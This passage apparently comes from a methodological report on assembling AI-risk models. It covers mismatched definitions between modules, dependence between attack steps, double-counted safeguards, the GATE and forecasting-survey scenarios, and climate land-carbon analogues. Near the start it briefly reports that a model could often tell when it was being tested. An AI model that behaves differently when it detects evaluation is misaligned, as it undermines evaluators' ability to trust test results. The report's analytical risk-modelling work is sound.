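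Published evaluations of dangerous abilities state whether safeguards were on, but this information is easily lost when a modeller copies a percentage into a spreadsheet. The simplest way to keep the setting with the number is to put it in the variable's name, for example "attack success rate, company filter on". Other test conditions should be kept with the results too. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, which makes its good behaviour in those tests harder to interpret. A harm module that applies such results to ordinary use assumes that the model behaves the same way when it detects no test.

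A figure measured with safeguards on also applies only to attackers who use the protected version. Christiano warns that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would leak or steal the system or the techniques behind it. In the example above, if one attacker in ten had a stolen copy without safeguards, the success rate would be

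0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%.

Attackers could still gain access to a model during a pause on its release, so a module that treats a pause as no access needs a separate assumption about theft.

### Defenders who stay still

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes most current risk models as snapshots, which show a likely route of attack against an assumed defender posture (the protection the modeller expects the target to have). Real defenders respond during an attack, which may last for weeks, and change their practices from month to month. Attackers adjust their tactics in turn. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack can represent the risks of a whole year, let alone several.

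Combining the snapshot with a forecast of improving AI creates a contradiction. Murray and colleagues describe the links between benchmark scores and risk in their cyberattack models as "static, forward-looking mappings". An evaluator can enter a future AI system's score, but unless someone also revises the other estimates, the calculation still assumes the defenders that the experts had in mind in 2025. Entering a score from 2029 would then produce an estimate of the damage that 2029 AI could do to 2025 defences.

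Suppose that 20% of attacks succeed today, and that experts expect 50% to succeed if attackers have much better AI and nothing else changes. Defenders will probably have better AI too, so the actual figure might be 25%, in which case the 50% estimate would overstate the risk by a factor of two. An estimate that ignores how people respond could also understate the risk. If attackers respond to better protection at banks by moving to hospitals, the success rate against banks may fall while total harm increases. We therefore can't tell the direction of the error without modeling how attackers and defenders respond.

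Jackson and colleagues describe several ways to model change over time. A modeller can give each variable a separate value for each period, add rules for how defenders respond, or simulate attackers and defenders as separate agents who react to each other. These methods need many more estimates. A model with twelve probabilities needs sixty if each one can differ in each of five years, and experts may have little evidence for the later years. The alternative is to keep the snapshot and replace it often, but participants in the workshop worried that the field has too few resources to do so. For a one-year estimate, the snapshot is usually a reasonable compromise. For a model that runs to 2040, the assembler should at least state which year its defences describe and calculate the result again, assuming that defenders improve.

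### What GATE leaves out of its economy

The economic module of GATE, Epoch AI's automation model, has its own simplified world state. It leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. People in the model cannot choose between work and leisure, or change what they buy as they become richer. The set of work tasks is fixed, so automation never creates new kinds of work. The module also leaves out market structure. It uses a single planner, which Epoch AI says avoids potentially arbitrary choices about how AI markets work.

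The missing competition matters most for risk. Rodriguez argues that companies find it hard to slow down because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Many arguments that safeguards will be weak depend on this kind of race. If an assembler takes the investment path from GATE and the chance of weak safeguards from someone who expects a race, the combined model includes both a single planner with no rivals and several companies racing each other. The assembler might decide that the investment path is close enough to what competing companies would choose, but this is a substantive judgement about the economy and the interface record should include it.

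GATE's optional settings are also part of its world state. One makes investors uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, which may make them invest more cautiously. Another makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits spread to others, so society invests too little in it. Two GATE results can therefore describe different worlds, and citing GATE alone does not identify which settings the user chose.

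### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

One way to keep modules consistent is to give the people who build them the same written scenario in advance. Climate researchers do this with shared socioeconomic pathways, and forecasters have begun to do it for AI. The largest example is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study in which experts predicted American economic growth under three scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between October 2025 and February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took participants eight hours on average.

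Participants estimated how likely each scenario was. They then forecast growth, employment and other measures, both in general and assuming a given scenario came true. The table summarises the scenarios and gives the economists' answers.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student; does half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
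| Moderate | Does almost all freelance coding jobs that take a person five days; robots do the dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks; shortens years of research to months or days; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The economists' general forecast, with no scenario specified, was 2.5% a year. Weighting the three growth figures by their probabilities gives

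38.6% × 2.0 + 47.4% × 2.6 + 14.0% × 3.3 ≈ 2.5.

The match is only approximate evidence of consistency, because the calculation mixes averages and medians, but it shows that the general forecast is a blend of three futures in which rapid progress has a small share. Combining this forecast with a risk estimate for AI that surpasses people at most tasks will probably make the economy in the combined model too small. The gap grows with time. For 2045–2049, the economists forecast growth of 2.5% a year in general and 3.5% after rapid progress, and by 2050 the economy would be about 25% larger in the rapid case. A module that ties the damage from attacks or the budgets of defenders to national output would have the same gap.

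Modellers may also count harm twice. Some economists who explained their forecasts for the rapid scenario mentioned social unrest, war or existential risk as possible drags on growth. A modeller who takes the 3.5% and then subtracts the expected losses from an AI catastrophe may subtract some of those losses twice. The forecasts do not show how much each economist allowed for these losses.

### Whether the experts pictured the same scenario

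Economists and AI experts read the same descriptions but gave different forecasts. In the scenario with rapid AI progress, the median forecast for annual economic growth in 2045–2049 was 5.3% among AI experts and 3.5% among economists. Either the two groups disagree about how the economy would respond to the same AI, or they pictured different AI.

The study cannot fully separate these explanations. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described abilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay use. Each participant therefore had to imagine the regulation. Each scenario also bundled many abilities together, and participants chose the one that fitted best. One person's rapid scenario might have excellent software and clumsy robots, while another's might have advanced versions of both. The rapid scenario also had no upper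 limit, so it covered AI that barely passed the threshold as well as AI far beyond it.

According to the study, these differences probably had a limited effect. In the written explanations, most people who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than described. Answers to another survey question partly support this view. Asked what share of working hours generative AI would assist in 2050 after rapid progress, economists said 62% and AI experts said 60%. The two groups seem to have pictured similar use of AI but drawn different conclusions about growth. Superforecasters said only 33%, yet forecast slightly higher growth than the economists, so the share of assisted hours is a weak guide to the growth people expect.

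Karger and colleagues also calculated where the economists' disagreement came from. For growth up to 2030, disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. A shared scenario would therefore have removed very little of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the 16.1% may include some differences in how people read the scenarios.

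Even one person's answers can describe inconsistent worlds. The researchers fitted probability distributions to each economist's forecasts and found that between 11% and 21% of them, depending on the question, were incoherent. For example, someone might give a narrow range for growth in general but a high probability to a rapid scenario with a very wide range, which leaves no possible range for the slower scenarios. The researchers excluded these cases, some of which may be due to the fitting method. If individual economists have difficulty being consistent within one survey, separate teams working months apart are likely to have more difficulty.

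Like other labels, a scenario name can be given different meanings. The study's abstract describes rapid progress as AI that surpasses people at "many" tasks, but its introduction uses "most". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, while in the summary in the study's introduction, robots can assist in any home or factory. As with definitions, an assembler should copy the original wording.

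Other researchers divide the future into three scenarios differently. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, use "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models AI automating a growing share of cognitive work. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The *Conference Report* on Threshold 2030, a meeting about AI's economic effects, describes three scenarios, the last of which has AI agents better than people at all cognitive labour. That is a higher bar on cognitive work than rapid progress, which requires superiority at most tasks, but rapid progress also includes capable robots. The top scenarios in these sets therefore describe different worlds and have no simple ranking.

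### Looking for one future that fits

To check a whole model, the auditor puts the conditions from every interface record into one table, with a row for each condition and a column for each module. The table below does this for an invented model of the damage from cyberattacks up to 2035.

| Condition | Timeline module | Attack module | Economic module | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and pauses | No slowdown | Companies pause for a year if a model fails a security test | Not considered | Contradiction |
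| Safeguards | Off when testers measured ability | On | Not considered | Compatible if the attack module applies them once |
| Defenders | Not considered | Protection as in 2026 | Security spending rises with output | Contradiction |
| Attackers | Not considered | 500 criminal groups, no states | Not considered | No conflict, but only one author considered it |
| Investment in AI | Doubles every two years | Not considered | Chosen by a planner | Compare the two paths |
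| Economic growth | 2.5% a year | Damage per attack stays constant | 6% a year | Contradiction |

An entry of "not considered" may hide a dependence. For example, the economic module's author did not consider pauses, but an economy that grows by 6% a year because of AI would presumably grow more slowly during one. The auditor should therefore ask each author whether the module's output would change if the condition in the neighbouring column held. If it would not, the omission is harmless.

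Comparing entries within each row finds only some of the contradictions. Suppose the timeline module assumes that governments will halt AI training after any AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people, the attack module predicts such an attack in 2028, and the economic module assumes that investment in AI training grows without interruption until 2035. Each assumption belongs in a different row. Any two of them can hold together, but all three cannot, because the attack would lead to a halt in 2028 and interrupt investment.

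The auditor should therefore finish by trying to write a short year-by-year history of one future that satisfies every row of the table. For the table above, this becomes impossible in the first year that an AI model fails its security test, because the attack module then includes a pause and the timeline module does not. If the risk model averages over several futures, the auditor writes a history for each and checks that every module uses the same futures with the same probabilities. The auditor needs at least a rough understanding of every module, and the exercise cannot prove that a risk model is consistent, since a history may leave out the detail that would cause a conflict. But it takes an hour or two, and it finds conflicts such as the one between the halt, the attack and the investment path, which comparing entries two at a time would not reveal.

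## Calculating how far a mismatch moves the combined estimate

An auditor who has found a mismatch needs to know how much it changes the final estimate, because some mismatches take weeks to repair and barely matter. The chain rule shows where to look. For a chain of n events in a world state W, it becomes

P(E₁ and … and Eₙ | W) = P(E₁ | W) × P(E₂ | E₁, W) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁, W).

Every factor is conditional on all earlier events and on the same world state W. A model that covers several world states needs a separate product for each, and the total is the average of these products, weighted by the probability of each world state.

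### Four kinds of error

| Error | What goes wrong in the formula | When the auditor can know the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | An event has one meaning in one factor and another meaning in the next | One event contains the other, and the narrower event is more dangerous |
| Wrong condition | W differs between factors | All the factors from the wrong world err the same way |
| Miscounted cases | Some cases enter twice or not at all | The auditor knows whether the miscounted item raises or lowers the estimate |
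| Dropped dependence | A factor ignores earlier events that affect it | The auditor knows whether the steps tend to succeed together, and whether the harm needs all of them or only one |

The first chain-rule example gave 12% instead of about 6% because it multiplied the forecast for AI that does most office work by the risk from AI that does all work. If the narrower event is more dangerous, this mismatch always gives too high a figure, because the forecast is too high for the narrower event and the risk is too high for the broader one. Under the same condition, the reverse mismatch always gives too low a figure. In this example, multiplying the 30% forecast for AI that does all work by the 11% risk from the broader class gives 3.3%. When the two events overlap but neither contains the other, the error can go either way.

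The direction of the error is clear if only one factor was estimated under the wrong condition. If two factors err in opposite directions, the direction depends on the relative sizes of their errors. In the example about a possible slowdown, combining the fast timeline with the cautious risk estimate gave 6%, far below the consistent 16%. If a slowdown reduced the risk only from 50% to 45%, the same combination would give 27%, above the consistent 19.5%.

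Counting a harm twice raises the total, and counting a safeguard twice lowers it. Counting an attack step twice also lowers it, because each extra factor below 100% shrinks the product. For this reason, Murray and colleagues sometimes leave the step of evading defences out of their cyberattack models. If the attackers' skill at evasion already affects the success rates of the other steps, adding a separate 70% success rate for evasion would wrongly cut the result by 30%.

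Omissions can also raise or lower an estimate. The same models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, which raises the estimates if safeguards work. But the method assigns zero probability to an attacker succeeding by a route outside the model, which lowers them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may produce lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Incomplete coverage alone would produce a lower bound, but an estimate that also ignores working safeguards could be above or below the true figure.

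Modellers can also count the same evidence twice. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates whether AI systems are conscious using indicators that it treats as independent once the feature they point to is known. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic, since several indicators may come from one underlying ability, but accepts it to keep the model manageable. The same problem could arise with two hacking benchmarks. If an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and dangerous systems are four times as likely as others to pass a test, passing raises the chance to 50%. Passing a second test that measures exactly the same skill adds no evidence, but a modeller who treats the result as independent will raise the chance to 80%. Murray and colleagues avoid this by linking each factor to a single benchmark, although they did so to limit the number of questions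 for experts.

### Dependence between steps

Ignoring dependence between steps can cause the largest errors, and the mistake is easy to miss because every input to the model may be correct. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each succeeds half the time, averaged over all the AI systems that attackers might use. If the steps are independent, all five succeed 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of the possible AI systems are good at hacking and manage each step 90% of the time, while the other half manage each step 10% of the time. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, so an evaluator who measured the steps separately would find no difference. But all five succeed

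½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

of the time, more than nine times as often. The chain rule gives the same answer when the modeller uses the right conditional probabilities. A system that completes the first step is probably one of the strong ones, so its chance of completing the second is 82%. The chances for the last three steps, each given success in all the earlier ones, are 89%, 90% and 90%. The independent calculation uses 50% throughout, as if success in one step revealed nothing about the next. The size of the error depends on how much the systems differ. If the strong ones managed each step 70% of the time and the weak ones 30%, all five steps would succeed 8.5% of the time.

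Safeguards raise the same problem. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten hypothetical safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time and would prevent a disaster by itself if it worked. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the figure is one in ten, and the last nine add no protection. Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared, though with notable variation. One possible shared weakness is that safe systems may perform worse than unsafe ones, which could lead a company under pressure to skip several techniques at once.

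Dependence between events can raise or lower the risk, so an auditor has to ask whether the harm requires every event in a group or only one of them. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents that work through a series of steps. When errors tend to occur together, the chance that all the steps fail goes up, but the chance that at least one fails goes down. The average number of errors stays the same, but they are concentrated in the same difficult cases. Similarly, an attacker who must complete five steps benefits when success in one goes with success in the others, while an attacker with two alternative routes is worse off. If each route works half the time, at least one works 75% of the time when they are independent, but only 50% of the time when they succeed or fail together.

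The direction of the error can be hard to judge when attacks are repeated. If a company faces 100 attacks and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one break-in is 63%. But the 1% might be an average over companies, where one in a hundred has no protection and the rest are immune. Then the chance for a company picked at random is only 1%. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe an opposite effect. Attackers learn from failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed, and a model that treats all attempts alike underestimates the chance of an eventual break-in. Both effects may be present, and only data on repeated attacks could show which is larger.

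### How current models handle dependence

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors and already required 50 estimates from each expert, so one extra question for each pair would nearly double the work. Jackson and colleagues also say that the parameters describing these connections may be too uncertain to be worth including.

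Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. For probabilities, they fit these answers to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related curve defined by a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its curve and combines the values to produce a range of results.

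This procedure captures dependence in several places. Experts estimate each step given that the previous one succeeded, which is equivalent to the chain rule if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. An expert who considers only the previous step would miss some of the dependence. In the five-step example, that expert would give 82% for every step after the first, and the combined estimate would be 22.6% instead of the correct 29.5%.

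The estimates are also conditional on a benchmark score. If that score showed whether an AI system was strong or weak, the modeller could use 90% or 10% for every step in the chain, and multiplying would be correct. The score helps less if systems with the same score differ greatly in their ability to attack real networks.

Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from one expert, chosen at random, which keeps that expert's general optimism or pessimism about AI intact. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps 90% and another gives each step 10%. Using one expert per run produces an average of 29.5%, while choosing an expert separately for each step would produce 3.1%.

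Uncertainty within one expert's answers is harder to deal with. An expert who does not know whether AI will be any good at hacking might give every step 50%, with a range from 10% to 90%. Unless the modeller links the steps, the simulation draws each one separately and may combine a very high value for one with a very low value for the next. The average result is then 3.1% however wide the ranges are, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Murray and colleagues suggest two remedies in their methodology. A modeller can add a node for the common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that feeds into several steps. If the cause is unknown, the modeller can use a copula, a function that makes separate quantities rise and fall together without changing the distribution of each. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of the cyberattack models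 for simplicity.

They also acknowledge that they do not model the connection between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two futures are equally likely. In one, 100 attackers make one attempt each and 10% succeed. In the other, 300 attackers do so and 30% succeed. The average number of successful attacks is 50, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 200 × 20% = 40.

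### Limits when the dependence is unknown

A modeller who cannot estimate the dependence can still calculate the widest range that is consistent with the separate probabilities. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them happen lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The upper limit holds because a chain cannot succeed more often than its least likely step. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. For five steps at 50%, the range is 0% to 50%. If the modeller is confident that success in one step never makes success in the others less likely, the lower limit rises to the result for independent steps, and the range narrows to 3.1% to 50%.

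A range this wide is rarely enough to settle a decision, but the calculation shows where dependence matters. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the probability that all five succeed is between 75% and 95%, and it is 77% if the steps are independent. An auditor short of time should therefore look first at long chains of uncertain steps.

When a model has many kinds of step, a program can search for the limits of the combined estimate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) estimates how likely an AI agent is to break rules about the flow of information. It uses linear programming, an optimisation technique, to find the pattern of dependence that makes a violation most likely. Monte Carlo simulation, which assumed independence, consistently underestimated this worst case. But specifying that the agent's input files were positively correlated made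 the worst case less severe. In the most dangerous pattern, the inputs were independent and only the failures to remove sensitive information were perfectly correlated. Assuming perfect correlation throughout is therefore not a reliable way to find a model's upper limit.

### Errors that compound and errors that cancel

When a model multiplies its modules' outputs together, errors at separate interfaces also multiply. If four interfaces each make the estimate 1.5 times too high, the combined estimate is 1.5⁴, or about five times, too high. If two make it 1.5 times too high and two make it 1.5 times too low, the errors cancel.

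Suppose that each of the four errors is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others. Of the 16 possible combinations, six cancel completely, eight leave the total too high or too low by a factor of 2.25, and two give the fivefold error. The model would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of giving a correct total despite a mistake at every interface, so a plausible total does not show that the modules are consistent. When the errors cancel, correcting only one of the four interfaces moves the total away from the truth.

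In practice the errors may be related. An assembler who always takes the more alarming reading of an ambiguous term, or always the more reassuring one, will shift the estimate in the same direction at every interface. An auditor who notices such a habit should expect the total error to be near one of the extremes.

An error in one part of the model changes the total less when the parts are added than when they are multiplied. If four types of attack each contribute a quarter of the expected damage, and the estimate for one is 1.5 times its correct value, the total is only 12.5% too high. It therefore makes sense to repair interfaces that affect the whole product before those that affect one part of a sum.

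### Why simulation intervals miss a mismatch

A Monte Carlo simulation varies each parameter's value but not its meaning. If two modules attach different meanings to a parameter, every run contains the same mistake. A wide range of results therefore doesn't allow for every kind of mistake, though readers may assume it does. Murray and colleagues say that their experts' confidence intervals reflect uncertainty "within the bounds of the model".

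The word "attempt", for example, can mean a campaign against thousands of people or an attack on one of them. Murray and colleagues had to separate the two in their model of criminals who steal login details through phishing emails. They treated the preparation of a campaign as always successful, so that the remaining probabilities all applied to single targets. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each run 10 campaigns a year, that each campaign sends 1,000 emails, and that 0.1% of emails lead to a successful attack. That makes 1,000 successful attacks a year. If the assembler counts campaigns as attempts, the model multiplies 1,000 campaigns by 0.1% and estimates one successful attack a year.

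If the simulation varies the number of campaigns per group from 5 to 20 and the success rate from 0.05% to 0.2%, the results run from 0.25 to 4 attacks a year. The correct answer is 250 times the top value, even though the 16-fold range looks suitably cautious. More runs or more experts would not help, since every run would still count campaigns.

If a module's author can say which meaning is right, the assembler corrects the model. If nobody can, the assembler should add an explicit switch, a variable with one setting for each possible meaning that applies to every module using it. Suppose a 10% risk estimate refers either to AI that matches a typical professional or to AI that surpasses every expert, and its author is no longer available. The forecast for 2040 gives a 60% chance of the first kind of AI and a 25% chance of the second. The model then gives 6% or 2.5%, leaving aside any harm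 from AI that never gets beyond the lower level. The assembler should report both results with their settings, and combine them only if there is a basis for estimating how likely each reading is.

Dependence can have a switch too, with one setting that treats the steps as independent and another that gives them a common cause. Three switches with two settings each need eight runs, or fewer if some combinations are impossible. Reporting a separate simulation range for each run lets readers see how much of the spread comes from uncertain numbers and how much from uncertain definitions.

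### Whether mismatches matter beside other uncertainty

A mismatch between modules can matter even when the risk estimates are very uncertain. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, human experts estimated much larger increases in risk from AI than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. An interface that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 looks minor next to that. But a careful report will mention the disagreement between estimators, whereas a mismatch is harder to notice because it shifts the whole range without making it wider. The five-step example also shows that leaving out a dependence can cause an error as large as a tenfold disagreement between experts.

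The objection is stronger when the model is meant to rank interventions. If one policy reduces risk by 40% and another by 25%, the first is better whether the starting risk is 3% or 12%. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for annual damage and still agree on which interventions are most valuable. They think rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough for setting priorities, while risk thresholds may need conservative assumptions and upper bounds. Murray and colleagues similarly consider their figures useful for comparing risks, but advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

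The objection fails for an absolute threshold. If a regulator's limit were 10%, the attack in the five-step example would be within the limit at 3.1% but not at 29.5%. Some industries have much stricter limits. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Nobody could use a model that might be wrong by a factor of five to show that an AI system met such a limit.

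Even a ranking is reliable only if the mismatch changes the estimate for every option by about the same proportion. Suppose a government can choose between two measures against the five-step attack. One improves security at two of the steps, stopping half of the attacks that reach each one, whatever AI the attackers use. The other restricts access to the strong AI systems, cutting their share of the systems available to attackers from half to a fifth.

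| Measure | Chance that all five steps succeed, if independent | Chance that all five steps succeed, with strong and weak AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| Better security at two steps | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| Restricted access to strong systems | 0.1% | 11.8% |

The independent model ranks restricted access first because restricting access lowers the average success rate at each of the five steps from 50% to 26%, and the model multiplies the five reductions together. In the model with two kinds of AI system, nearly all successful attacks come from the strong systems, so cutting their share by 60% cuts successful attacks by about 60%, while better security cuts them by 75%. A modeller who needs only a ranking should therefore compare the two measures under each setting of every switch. If the order stays the same, the mismatch does not affect the choice.

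## Tests that find mismatches in an assembled model

An interface record can only show a mismatch that someone thought to write down. An auditor can find some of the others by running the assembled model and checking whether the results make sense. The table lists six tests from least to most effort, with rough estimates for a model with about ten interfaces. It makes sense to start at the top, because a quick test may find an error that would spoil a longer one.

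| Test | Rough effort | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking units, ranges and dates | Minutes per run, after a few days of setting up | Annual rates used as totals, impossible dates | Different meanings with the same unit |
| Asking two modules for the same quantity | A few hours | Conflicting growth, spending or attack numbers | Errors that both modules share |
| Extreme inputs | A day | Double counting, inputs that have no effect | Errors by a constant factor |
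| Back-casting | Weeks | Large errors about frequent events | Errors smaller than the gaps in the records |
| Replacing a module with a trusted reference | Weeks or months | A module that responds wrongly to its inputs | Errors in the reference |
| Asking experts what future they pictured | Weeks, and several experts' time | Unstated background conditions | Assumptions that everyone shares |

### Checking units, ranges and dates

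A program can compare the records on both sides of every interface each time someone changes the model. The records need more specific units than software normally requires, because a probability has no physical unit and an ordinary unit checker will accept an annual risk where the model needs a ten-year total. If modellers declare "probability per year" and "probability over ten years" as different units, the program can reject the connection.

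Range checks are most useful when they compare variables with each other. The probability of arrival by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one by the same date, so a model that gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2040 and Exceptional AGI, the broader event, a 35% chance must contain an error. The program can also flag a forecast that puts probability on years already past, or a parameter that is older than the AI system it is supposed to describe.

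The same checks find ordinary programming mistakes. De Rigo (2013) warned that software errors in large environmental models can subtly change their results, and possibly the public decisions based on them. He discussed two remedies, free software and semantic transparency, which broadly means making clear what the data in a program stand for. But a program will still accept one quantity in place of another if they have the same unit, range and date, even when their meanings differ, like the two kinds of nitrogen in the lake example.

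### Asking two modules for the same quantity

Many modules calculate or assume quantities that they never pass to other modules. For example, a timeline module and an economic module both need a figure for investment in AI, but the assembled model may connect them only through the arrival date. The auditor can print both figures and compare them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the timeline module assumes AI investment of $500 billion in 2026, doubling every two years. Investment then reaches $16 trillion in 2036. The economic module assumes a world economy of $120 trillion in 2026 that grows 6% a year, reaching about $215 trillion in 2036, with 3% of it, or $6.4 trillion, going to AI. The timeline therefore depends on about two and a half times as much investment as the economic module allows for.

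Two modules can have the same total but different parts. One attack module might have 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, and another 100 attempts with a 10% rate. Both give ten successful attacks, but a policy that deters half of the attackers may have quite different effects if those in the first module are amateurs and those in the second are professionals. An auditor should therefore compare the parts as well as the totals. Matching totals are also weak evidence that the total is right if both modules took it from the same report.

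### The gap in land carbon

Climate scientists found a very large mismatch by comparing two estimates of the same quantity. To assess their collective progress under the Paris Agreement, governments periodically compare national inventories, in which countries report their emissions, with the results of integrated assessment models. These models combine the economy, energy and land use to calculate how fast emissions must fall to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C. Both sources estimate how much CO₂ human activity on land has released or absorbed in recent years, mainly through clearing and growing forests.

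*Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries' climate progress* (Grassi, Stehfest and colleagues, 2021) found that, for 2005–2015, five integrated assessment models put net emissions from land an average of 5.5 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year above the inventories. That gap is more than a tenth of all human CO₂ emissions. When the researchers separated emissions from removals, they found that emissions, mainly from deforestation, differed by only 1 billion tonnes, while removals, mostly by forests, differed by 4.5 billion. Most of the gap therefore came from how the models and the inventories counted forest growth.

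They considered three explanations. The models might simplify forest management too much, the inventories might be inaccurate, or the two sides might mean different things by human-caused. The first two are difficult to quantify, but anyone can investigate the third by reading the definitions. These differ in two ways:

- **Causes of growth.** Forests absorb CO₂ partly because people plant and harvest them, and partly because extra CO₂ in the air and a changing climate make trees grow faster. The models count only the first effect as human-caused. Inventories generally count all growth on managed land, because countries measure trees in the field and such measurements cannot separate the causes.
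- **Area.** The models treat forest as managed if it supplies wood commercially. Inventories also include forest that people manage for ecological or social purposes.

Grassi, Rogelj and Stehfest's one-page summary of the work, *Adjusting land mitigation pathways improves the assessment of global climate progress*, describes the gap as "mostly a labelling issue", because countries label as human-caused some of the growth that the models label as natural. Managed forests account for about four fifths of the gap between the inventories and the land-use model that the UN's climate panel used in its 2013–14 reports. Crops, pasture and peat probably explain the rest.

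The mismatch had existed for years. The guidelines that countries follow date from 2006, and scientists were pointing out the mismatch by 2017. The two communities had developed their methods separately and for different purposes, and Grassi and colleagues consider each method valid in its own context. The mismatch became a serious practical problem once the Paris Agreement required governments to compare the two sets of numbers.

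Changing the inventories would have meant changing international rules, so the researchers adjusted the models' results. They used a vegetation model to estimate the CO₂ that forests absorb because of environmental change, and added the share absorbed on managed land. No maps were available of the forests that the inventories count as managed, so the researchers used a map of forests that are no longer intact, which cover a similar total area. In pathways that limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C, the adjustment lowered total emissions before net zero by 120–192 billion tonnes.

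### How the translation moved net zero

*Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks* (Gidden, Gasser and colleagues, 2023) converted 914 of the 1,202 pathways the UN's climate panel had assessed to the definition of emissions that inventories use. The others lacked enough data on land use. After conversion, the 1.5 °C pathways reach net-zero CO₂ one to five years earlier, need emission cuts by 2030 that are 3–6 percentage points larger, and have total emissions up to net zero that are 15–18% lower.

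The translation changes no forecast of warming, because the same trees absorb the same CO₂ under either definition, but it does move the date of net zero. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose net emissions by the models' definition are 10 billion tonnes and fall by 1 billion a year, so they reach zero after ten years. If the inventories count an extra 2 billion tonnes of forest uptake, they start at 8 billion and reach zero after eight. A government that took the ten-year target from the models and measured progress with inventories would believe the world had met the target two years early. Warming would not yet have stopped, because that depends on reaching zero by the models' definition.

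The gap also changes over time. It averaged 4.4 billion tonnes a year in 2000–2020, but in the 1.5 °C pathways it falls almost to zero in the 2050s and 2060s, mainly because trees gain less extra growth once CO₂ in the air stops rising. If the extra uptake in the example has shrunk to 0.5 billion tonnes by then, the inventories reach zero after nine and a half years. A constant correction of 2 billion tonnes would then put the date a year and a half too early.

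Earlier comparisons of national pledges with the pathways either used a constant correction or left land out. Gidden and colleagues found a gap between pledges and the median 2 °C pathway that was about 18% larger than in a recent estimate that used a constant, and a gap for 1.5 °C that was about 4% smaller.

The match between the translated pathways and the inventories over 2000–2020 is weaker evidence for the translation than it looks, because Gidden and colleagues gave more weight to runs of their carbon model that agreed with the inventories for those years. This partly guaranteed a match. They also used only one carbon model, and say that using others would make the results more robust. A modeller who adjusts a translation until two modules agree has the same problem, and needs separate evidence that the translation is right, such as the wording of the definitions.

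### Extreme inputs

An extreme-input test gives the model a value so high, so low or so certain that the correct output is obvious. If nobody attacks, the model should show no damage from AI-enabled attacks. If powerful AI never arrives, the model should return the level of risk that exists without it. If moving the arrival date from 2027 to 2100 does not change the estimated harm, the harm module is probably not using the date. titotal's critique of AI 2027 includes an example of an extreme input, a reader's run with an absurdly small starting value.

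Extreme runs can reveal that two modules count the same safeguard. In the earlier example, attacks succeeded 40% of the time without the AI company's filter and 20% with it, but the model gave 10%. If the auditor turns the filter off in the capability module, the result rises to 20%, and if the auditor then removes the allowance for safeguards from the harm module, it rises to 40%. Only one filter exists, so only one of these changes should have had an effect.

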